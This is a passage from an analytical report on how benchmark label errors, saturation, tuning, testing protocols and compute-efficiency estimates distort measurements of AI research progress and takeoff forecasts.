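The highest score that a system can earn by answering correctly is often below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained models to find examples with doubtful labels in ten widely used test sets, then showed each one to five paid workers. If fewer than three agreed with the official label, the example counted as an error. On average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with a range from 0.15% on MNIST to about 10% on QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The true rates may be higher, since nobody checked the examples that the models did not flag.

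The rate for MNIST is 15 images out of 10,000, and the best methods now make only 13 mistakes, so there may be no real progress left to measure on MNIST.

If 3% of the official answers are wrong and systems always lose those points, the scores in the first table become 87.3%, 92.2%, 94.6% and 95.8%. An analyst who knows the ceiling c can recover the true growth by replacing the odds s/(1 − s) with s/(c − s). The table shows the yearly gains in log-odds for different assumptions about the ceiling.

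| Assumed ceiling | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 98% | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 97% (correct) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 96% | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.92 |

Ignoring wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key makes steady progress look like a slowdown as scores near the ceiling. But setting the ceiling even one point too low to account for them makes the same progress look like a sharp acceleration. Correcting growth rates near the ceiling therefore requires a more accurate estimate of the answer key's error rate than most benchmarks have.

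Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, show how uncertain these estimates can be. They gave several leading models questions from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, gives the same farm ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in another. They report in the text that 5% of GSM8K problems are faulty, but the counts for their sample of 300 imply about 9%.

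A model can still be marked correct on a faulty question. If a question is ambiguous, for example, every model may happen to interpret it the way its writer did. The ceiling can therefore be higher than the share of sound questions.

On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. The remaining failures were real errors, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model got everything right. When asked which of two events happened second, several models gave the first event more than 85% of the time. Because faulty questions can put some points out of reach, a small gain in score near the ceiling can be a large cut in real errors. If three of the last five points are out of reach, going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the recorded errors but half of the real ones.

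The record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which OpenAI describes as a slowdown. This is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.15 if the ceiling is 84%, as OpenAI's count of faulty problems implies. The 1.15 figure is probably too high, since models that remembered the original fixes could pass some of the faulty tests.

Models can also learn to reproduce wrong labels without having seen the test. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse than the smaller ones on the same images once the labels were corrected. The ranking of models on the whole benchmark didn't change, but this effect inflates the scores of larger models more.

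Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that the makers of new benchmarks often copy wrong answers from old ones. Using 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions, they flagged 874 questions on which stronger models seemed less likely than weaker ones to match the official answer. GPT-5.4 judged the official answer wrong or debatable for 81% of these, compared with 3% of the others. Errors from GSM8K turned up in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of one problem. On questions with wrong official answers, one model for grading answers matched the official answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel can't tell whether it had trained on the questions or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but either would let a model score higher than it would by answering every question correctly.

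### How many benchmarks are saturated?

A state-of-the-art curve can be flat even when the benchmark hasn't reached its ceiling. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* gives two other possible reasons: methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. The study sorted 1,079 score curves from computer vision and language processing by shape. Scores grew fairly continuously in 460 of them and soon levelled off in 378. In the other 241, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply, which is why it is risky to extrapolate a flat curve.

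The study measured each improvement as a share of the total rise from the first result to the last, which is a sensible way to compare the shapes of the curves. But every curve then ends at 100%, whether the benchmark went from 20% to 90% or from 89% to 90%, so this scale doesn't show how much progress there was.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation more strictly. A benchmark is saturated if its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the best models are indistinguishable at a low score, they call the benchmark stagnated rather than saturated, because a new kind of model may still do much better.

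They calculate an index for 60 text-based benchmarks from the scores of the top five models:

1. They estimate the standard error of each score s as √(s(1 − s)/√n), where n is the number of test questions.
2. They combine the standard errors of the first and fifth models to get the standard error of the difference between them.
3. They divide the actual difference by this standard error to get R.
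4. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, labeled high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The index uses the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

The share of benchmarks counted as saturated also depends heavily on using √n in the first step, where the ordinary formula uses n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that a few very large test sets would not dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the first and fifth models score 95% and 93%. Their formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the difference and an index of 0.70, so the benchmark counts as saturated. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.34 points and an index of almost zero.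 When they tried the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. The ordering is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set:

- **Age.** Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was among the most consistent predictors when they analysed all the properties together.
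- **Test set size.** Larger test sets had lower saturation. Part of this is automatic, because a larger n lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.
- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though differences in age make this comparison uncertain.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. The four benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as the public ones, but so small a sample is weak evidence. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and the same was true of varied questions compared with templated ones. Benchmarks in several languages were less saturated than English ones, mostly because they were newer. Citation counts did not predict saturation after controlling for age.

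### Replacing one benchmark with the next

Vendrow and colleagues describe the typical life cycle of a benchmark. Models score below 50% when it is introduced, scores climb to 90% or 95%, and the field moves on to a harder benchmark. The first models tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored as low as 6.2%, and later ones passed 90%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) adds GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to the list of saturated tests and recommends looking for tasks that models still struggle with.

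Replacing a benchmark in this way can make progress look faster. OpenAI moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, where the record rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is a gain of 0.32 log-odds a month, compared with 0.06 in the last six months on the old test. An analyst who joined the two series would conclude that progress had become more than five times as fast. Much of the difference comes from the old test's ceiling. If that ceiling was 84%, growth on the old test was 0.19 a month, and the new rate is only 1.7 times as high. We can't correct the new test in the same way, because its record is already above the share of its problems that are sound.

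The choice of tests can distort the growth rate even without a ceiling. Models do badly on some tasks partly because developers have neglected them, so a researcher who picks a task because models do badly on it will often pick a neglected one. Once the benchmark draws attention to that task, developers can improve their models' scores quickly.

Suppose ability across all tasks rises by 0.5 in log-odds each year. A new benchmark covers a task on which models start 2 log-odds below their average, and the gap halves each year once developers notice it. Scores on the benchmark then rise by 1.5 in the first year and 1.0 in the second. If researchers keep replacing the benchmark with a similar one every two years, the joined series rises by 1.25 a year. This is 2.5 times the true rate, and it inflates r by the same factor. If they later start replacing benchmarks every year, measured growth rises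 by 20%, to 1.5 a year, although the true rate hasn't changed.

Replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones can also bias the measured growth rate downward. It removes tasks on which progress was fast, and some of the new tasks may be hard for lasting reasons, so progress on them may be slower than average. Epoch AI suggests new tests that use images, take longer, are harder to grade, or go beyond what human experts can do, and progress in these areas may differ from progress on short written questions. To measure the bias, researchers would have to choose some tasks regardless of how well current models do on them.

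An analyst can join the old and new series by adding up gains in log-odds only if a unit means the same on both tests. The obvious way to check is to run some of the same models on both. Suppose two models score 88% and 92% on the old test, and 20% and 40% on the new one. They are 0.45 apart in log-odds on the old test and 0.98 apart on the new one, so the same difference in ability looks 2.2 times as large on the new test. Without a correction, measured r will jump by a factor of 2.2 at the join.

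The correction is hard to make accurately because the old test is close to its ceiling by the time the new one appears. If the old test has 500 questions and the two models make independent mistakes, their four-point difference has a standard error of 1.9 points. Varying the difference by one standard error either way gives conversion factors from about 1.5 to 4, even if the scores on the new test are exact. More models and more questions would narrow this range. But the analyst still has to choose between the old test's units and the new one's for the joined series, and in this example r is 2.2 times as high in the new units. The choice is harmless only if the analyst knows how either unit converts into research labour.

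## How much of a gain comes from changed testing conditions or better tuning?

A new method can outscore an old one because it is better, but also because its developers tuned it more carefully or tested it under easier conditions. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, write the accuracy of an image classifier as

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

where A is the network's design, T is the way researchers train it, and N is noise, including the luck of picking the best of many runs. Researchers who propose a new design tend to credit it with the whole gain, even if T changed too. To check, someone has to go back and give the old design the same care.

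### Old methods with proper tuning

For *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected published scores from 108 papers that appeared between 1998 and 2008, without re-running any experiments. All the papers used test collections from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. Dozens of them reported improvements, many statistically significant, yet scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend over the decade. The new methods usually beat a weak baseline, often one that scored below the median system in the original TREC evaluation. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, reports that on one collection an open-source search engine from 2005 beat all but four of the results published after its release. Scores did keep rising on a web-search task from 2003.

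Adding up the published improvements in search would have suggested rapid progress. A curve of the best score to date would have correctly shown almost no progress, because a system sets a record only by beating every earlier score, not just the baseline its developers chose.

The curve is a weaker safeguard when other parts of the system change along with the method. In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar pictures close together, which is useful for tasks such as image search. Published accuracy rose steeply between 2006 and 2019, with many papers reporting more than double the accuracy of a 2006 method. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-ran 13 methods from those years, plus a variant of one, using the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning for each. They tuned on part of the training data, whereas most earlier researchers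 had tuned on the test set.

Most of the rise disappeared. In the higher-scoring of the two set-ups, the 2006 method came first on pictures of birds, with 68.1%. The best newer methods beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on household products. Part of the published rise had come from better networks. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a network that scored 48.7% on the birds before any metric learning, while competing methods had used one that scored 41.1%. These better networks did improve image search, but they came from research on image classification. An analyst who counted only metric-learning researchers as the input would therefore overestimate r.

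Tuning can also reverse a ranking. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retrained three designs using an automatic tuner that needed thousands of trial runs. The table gives the perplexity of models of similar size on a standard set of newspaper text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for each word, so lower is better.

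| Design | Earlier published result | After re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS, found by automated search (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After Melis and colleagues retuned the designs, the newest went from leading the oldest, the LSTM, by 5 points to trailing it by 1.4. They consider a difference of 1.0 reliable. The LSTM also won on a set of Wikipedia articles, and the designs nearly tied on a third dataset. The highway network may have improved less because its inventors had already tuned it well. The record for models of this size on the first dataset still improved from 64.0 to 58.3, which was real progress, but it came from tuning rather than the new designs.

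In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural-network recommender methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only 7. They ran these 7 with the original code, data and published settings, and compared them with simple older methods, tuning each older method with 35 trials. The simple methods often beat 6 of the 7. On one dataset, a neural method put the right item in its top five 42% of the time, compared with 54% for recommending the most popular items to everyone. The seventh neural method beat the simple ones but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural methods that were reproducible.

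The results for image generators were more mixed. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The study used nearly the same network design throughout and tried 100 random settings for each kind on each of four datasets. With enough tuning, most kinds reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. But some gaps remained on a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. One later version scored 30 to the original's 55 on celebrity faces, but 20 to the original's 7 on handwritten digits. A worse version could also beat a better one if more settings were tried for it, so published rankings partly reflected computing power.

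In some fields, nobody can tell how much of the claimed progress is real. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) tabulated results from 81 papers on pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parameters. The papers covered 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 of them. More than a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any earlier pruning method. Blalock and colleagues concluded that the published results were too inconsistent to measure progress. They didn't re-run the 81 methods, although JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* says they evaluated 81 algorithms and found no clear improvement over ten years. In a separate experiment, they pruned over 800 networks with five simple methods and found the choice of starting network could change which method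 looked better.

People are more likely to audit a field if they already suspect a problem, so we can't infer from these audits how common phantom progress is in machine learning as a whole.

### Does a better recipe count as an idea?

ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, scored 75.3% on ImageNet with its original training recipe. Wightman and colleagues trained the same architecture with newer techniques and reached 80.4%. This 5.1-point gain is two-thirds of the gap between the original score and the 82.9% of the best model that Recht and colleagues tested.

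Some of this gain came from more computation, since the new recipe made 600 passes through the training images instead of 90. But a cheaper version with 100 passes over smaller images still reached 78.1%. So more than half of the gain, 2.8 of 5.1 points, took no more training computation than the original recipe. (They also cropped the test images less tightly, which may have helped a little.)

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) raised ResNet-200's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% with new training methods, then to 83.4% with two small design changes. The largest single gain, 1.5 points, came from reducing weight decay, the penalty on large weights during training. Longer training alone lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, because the network overfitted until they added techniques to prevent it.

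A better training recipe counts as an idea by Bloom and colleagues' definition, because it raises performance. It would be strange to count a new kind of layer but not a discovery about how to train it. The estimate of r depends on whether the analyst's input covers the effort of finding the recipe, including the computing power for trial runs.

ResNet-50's score of 75.3% was a fair measure of what the network could do in 2015, because nobody knew the 2021 training recipe then. The later gains still happened, but retraining ResNet-50 with that recipe changes our view of which research produced them.

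Gains over an old method overstate progress, however, if the method scored badly because later researchers ran it carelessly. In metric learning, many papers repeated low scores for one of the 2006 methods. Those scores seem to come from an implementation with a key setting about ten times too high, and fixing that setting took no new idea.

### The same model under different conditions

A language model's score depends on how it is tested as well as how it was trained. The tester chooses the prompt, how many worked examples it includes, how many attempts the model gets, and how long it may reason. Longer tasks also require agent software, which lets the model run commands, read the output and continue.

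Several groups have measured how much scores change when the model stays the same. The table draws on runs by Epoch AI and two accounts of its later tests, one by The Decoder and one in gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). It also draws on experiments in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) and Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus's *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

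| Benchmark and model | What differed | Spread in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.1 | Epoch AI's agent software (68%) or OpenAI's own test (76.3%) | 8.3 | gu-log |
| GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 | Epoch AI's average over 16 runs (55%) or the developer's figure (65%) | 10 | Epoch AI |
| GPQA Diamond, one model | Test configuration (74% to 80%) | 6 | The Decoder |
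| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Computing resources for the test environment | 6 | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models | Nothing except chance, between single runs | 2.2 to 6.0 | Bjarnason and colleagues |

Epoch AI attributes the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test settings but can't say which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words). Three common software libraries use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Chance may also explain part of the gap for GPT-5.1, but probably not all of it.

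Worked examples can matter far more for an individual model. In the arithmetic study by Zhang and colleagues, a different set of examples raised one model's score from 18.7% to 76.0%. Scores also depend on how the tester collects answers. On multiple-choice questions, the tester can have the model write out an answer or can compare the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) warns that comparing probabilities may overstate ability by favouring models that suit the answer format.

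A model with an even chance of solving each problem scores 50% with one attempt, but 87.5% if it gets three independent attempts and only one has to be correct. Real gains from extra attempts are smaller because a model fails some problems every time.

In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, test scores rose by about 28 points a year across five models. The 8.3-point spread for GPT-5.1 on the same benchmark is about 30% of a year's gain. Closer to the ceiling, the record rose by only 6.0 points in six months, so the choice of protocol can change a score there by more than half a year of progress does.

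But the spread, like any score inflation, affects a growth rate only if it changes over time. Suppose developers switched from the weaker protocol to the stronger one during a year in which scores rose by 28 points. The models would have gained only 19.7 points, so the measured gain would be 42% too high. Averaged over three years, the same one-time switch would add less than 3 points a year.

Testing protocols change between releases. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems and gave it a planning tool. It tested Claude 4 on all 500 without that tool and with extended reasoning turned off, then turned reasoning on for Claude Opus 4.6. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench sets new limits on time, processors and memory, repairs tasks, and drops saturated ones. Fewer timeouts should raise scores, while removing the easiest tasks should lower them. None of the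 measurements in the table follows one model through several years of protocol changes, so they show only how large the growth bias could be.

Agent software raises the same question as training recipes. The points it adds are research output if its developers are counted in the input. A longer reasoning budget raises scores mostly by using more computing power. The two sources of gains are hard to separate in practice because some agents set the reasoning effort themselves, so Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and agent.

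### Re-running old systems

One correction is to test old models again under current conditions. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 40% for its old model and later 70% for its new one, having changed the protocol in between. Running both models under both protocols might give these invented results:

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 52% | 70% |

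The new model accounts for 20 points of the published 30-point gain if we compare both models under the new protocol, but only 12 under the old one. The new model benefits more from the new protocol than the old model does, so neither figure is more correct. Similarly, Wightman and colleagues found that the best training recipe for one image classifier isn't always the best for another, so giving both the same recipe can favour one of them.

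The problem is worst when an old model never learned to call external programs, because it will fail in agent software built around them. Learning to use tools is a real advance, but the old model might have done much better with software designed for it, so the re-run can exaggerate how far models have improved. The fairest comparison would give each model the best agent software people could build for it, but that takes a lot of work for a model nobody uses any more.

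Many old models also can't be re-run, because a model whose weights aren't public becomes unavailable when its developer retires it. These closed models have set many of the records, so re-runs may miss much of the state-of-the-art curve. According to LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures*, providers also change the model behind a fixed name, so a score from May might be impossible to reproduce in July.

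Re-runs also need many repetitions. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs, even at temperature 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between single runs of two models has a standard error of 2.1 points. Averaging 25 runs of each model cuts the standard error to 0.4 points but takes 25 times as much compute.

It would often be easier to measure how much of a gain comes from changed testing conditions if testers who changed a protocol ran current models under both the old and new versions while those models were still available. METR re-estimated the time horizons of some older models when it revised its time-horizon series, but developers rarely publish such comparisons when they release a new model.

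### Reporting score against cost

Another correction is to report the cost of each score. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites a score of 37.6% at $2.20 per task on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It also cites a score of 54% at $30 per task for a system that repeatedly refines its answers. The two systems may use different models, so we can't attribute the whole 16-point difference to spending. But a curve that showed only the 54% score would leave out a nearly fourteenfold difference in cost.

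An analyst who has each system's scores at several budgets can compare systems at equal cost or at equal scores. Suppose last year's system scored 50% at $8 per task, and this year's scores 50% at $2 and 65% at $8. At equal cost, the gain is 15 points, but the analyst still has to choose a scale. At equal scores, the cost has fallen by a factor of four, or two halvings. The fall in cost is more useful for a takeoff forecast, because the usual threshold of r = 1 applies to computing costs.

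Without cost data, readers can mistake extra spending for progress. Epoch AI's capability index uses each model's highest score across levels of reasoning effort. That makes sense for measuring the most a model can do, but it also lets a developer raise a model's score by offering a more expensive setting.

Cost curves also have limits. If no old system could score 65% at any price, there is no earlier cost to compare with the new one. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or a provider accepts a lower profit, and neither comes from research on AI software. Counting the words or word fragments a model produces avoids the effect of prices, but each one takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. The cost per task also leaves out training. A developer can train a small model longer to match a larger one, which makes each answer cheaper but may increase the total computation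 used.

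## Can progress be measured by the compute that new methods save?

A developer can set a record by finding a better method or by training a larger model on more data. To separate the two, researchers estimate training compute efficiency, which rises as the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to reach some score and this year's need 50, efficiency has doubled. Takeoff forecasts usually rely on this quantity, and Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that governments could require companies to report it.

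Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute, the amount that the old methods would need to match the new model, then grows twelvefold. Let the score S rise with the logarithm of effective compute:

S = a + b ln(E × C)

Here C is training compute, E is efficiency, and a and b are constants. The score rises by b ln 12 each year, of which b ln 3 comes from efficiency. Ideas therefore account for ln 3 / ln 12, or 44%, of the gain, and extra compute for the other 56%.

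These rates are realistic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses almost the same ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold, which would put the share of ideas anywhere from 30% to 53%.

An analyst who treated the whole rise in S as research output, but counted only researchers as input, would get an r about 2.3 times too high. Changes in compute growth can also look like changes in the pace of research. If compute growth rose from twofold to fourfold a year, the score would climb 39% faster even if the pace of research stayed the same.

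### Fixing the score

One way to isolate the effect of new ideas is to fix a score and track the compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the ImageNet score of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed to reach that score. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. From 2012 to 2019, the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

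The 44-fold saving depends on some minor choices. AlexNet made 90 passes through the data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and stopping there would cut the saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training. This often raised the measured saving two- to fourfold, though it made no meaningful difference to the networks' final accuracy.

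The choice of score can matter far more. Hernandez and Brown got a similar halving time, 17 months, when they fixed a higher score. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports halving times from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%. The second figure amounts to a 250,000-fold saving each year. Early networks might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so nearly all progress at that threshold counts as better methods.

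The fixed-score method also leaves out the breakthrough that first makes a score possible, because tracking starts only once a system has reached that score. The 44-fold saving therefore excludes AlexNet, which was itself a large advance. Hernandez and Brown think their figure is probably too low for this reason.

### Fitting an equation

The alternative is to fit one equation to many models, with compute, data and date as the explanations for performance. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet, starting from an earlier collection of 124 models. They write accuracy P as

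P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year (year − 2012) + α_compute ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year (year − 2012) + β_data ln(data)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either compute or data can hold accuracy down. A later date and more compute both raise C. The ratio of their coefficients is therefore an exchange rate, in which a year of better methods is worth multiplying compute by exp(α_year/α_compute). The time in which methods halve the compute requirement is

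ln 2 × α_compute/α_year

With their estimates of 0.154 and 0.159, this is about 8 months. When they refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data, the average was 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by prediction loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, in this case Wikipedia articles and newspaper stories. Their equation for the loss L is

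L = (A/N^α) e^(−α_year t) + (B/D^β) e^(−β_year t)

N is the number of parameters, D is now the amount of training text, and t is time in years. Better methods shrink each term just as a larger model or more text would. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at a rate of α_year/α + β_year/β. They estimated that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

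Extended over 2014 to 2023, their results imply that new methods saved about 22,000-fold in compute, while training compute grew about a millionfold. By that estimate, new methods account for 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But they did not observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the data.

Compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate with any equation. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by one of the study's researchers, reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The post also gives a wider interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year, based on updated data.

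### Estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replace the loss with a capability score that a statistical model derives from results on 38 benchmarks. They relate a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in one generation share the same methods and data, so they should differ only in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, the quality of the methods, b, rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would have required exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year. New methods thus cut the compute needed for the same performance about sixfold each year.

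The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give savings of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third gives 20-fold, and the full range is from 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, applies the fixed-score method to another index. It tracks the model that had reached each score with the least compute so far. Its 60-fold figure is a weighted average over score levels. Epoch AI lists a median of 16-fold for the same work, and an overall guess of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

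In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) also allow for differences between developers. They studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. Methods shared across the field cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or by a factor of roughly 3.4 a year.

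Even so, they conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, because the best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold. That growth partly reflects which models were in their data. The first top model in their data was Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 months earlier. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have risen only about 14-fold over the same period, and shared methods would account for a little over 40% of the growth in effective compute.

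Their fixed-score results are just as sensitive to which developers are included. The compute needed to reach a low score fell 50-fold among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.

### Old ideas at a larger scale

All these equations assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption while trying to identify which innovations produced the 22,000-fold saving in language models.

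They started with a small transformer, the design behind most current language models, and undid one improvement at a time, such as a newer method of tracking word order. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. The combined saving relative to an LSTM, the older design, was 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold.

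A second experiment compared LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all below 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. By contrast, a modern transformer's compute advantage over one without the later improvements stayed at about the same factor as scale increased.

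Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute that developers used in 2023. The shares in the table are on a logarithmic scale.

| Innovation | Saving at the 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
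| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two innovations account for 88% of the total compute savings, and both save more as compute grows. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold saving per year from 2012 to 2023.

To see how rising compute can look like new ideas, let the loss be K C^(−p) with the old method and M C^(−q) with the new one, where q is larger than p. If the new method saves a factor f, it reaches the same loss with compute C/f:

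K C^(−p) = M (C/f)^(−q)

Solving for f gives a constant times C^(1 − p/q), so the saving grows with compute. If p/q is two-thirds, for example, the saving grows with the cube root of compute. A method that cuts compute use tenfold today will cut it 100-fold when developers use 1,000 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that takes five years. Measured efficiency then rises by 59% a year, even if nobody invents a new method.

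Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of ever larger transformers, each using a technique that halves the compute it needs. Efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a transformer without the technique.

The savings are real, since an LSTM of today's size would need far more compute, but they come from a discovery made in 2017 and from later spending on computers. If 59% growth of this kind is part of the threefold yearly gain in the opening example, new ideas contribute only 1.9-fold a year, and their share of the rise in scores falls from 44% to 26%. In that case, a takeoff forecast with fixed computing power should use the 1.9-fold gain, because an r based on the threefold gain would be about 70% too high.

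The size of this effect is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figures rely on extending the trend to about 100,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the total when they varied the difference between the slopes by 25%, but they acknowledge that more tuning might improve the LSTM at larger scales. The historical data can't resolve this uncertainty, because the equations in the 2024 language-model study fitted the data almost as well when they let scaling behaviour change over time.

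### Better data and later training

Much of the measured saving may come from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has contributed far more than most of the recent changes to the networks.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured compute savings by training small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute requirement 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The largest training runs now use over 10^26 operations, and Patel and Han point out that careful data filtering may matter less for large models, while better recipes may matter more.

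As with training recipes, r will be too high if the input leaves out the effort of producing better data. That effort is considerable. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, one supplier of training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Some of the measured saving also comes from leaving out part of the compute used. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation lets other developers catch up using less compute, but does not by itself let the leading developer train a better model with the same compute.

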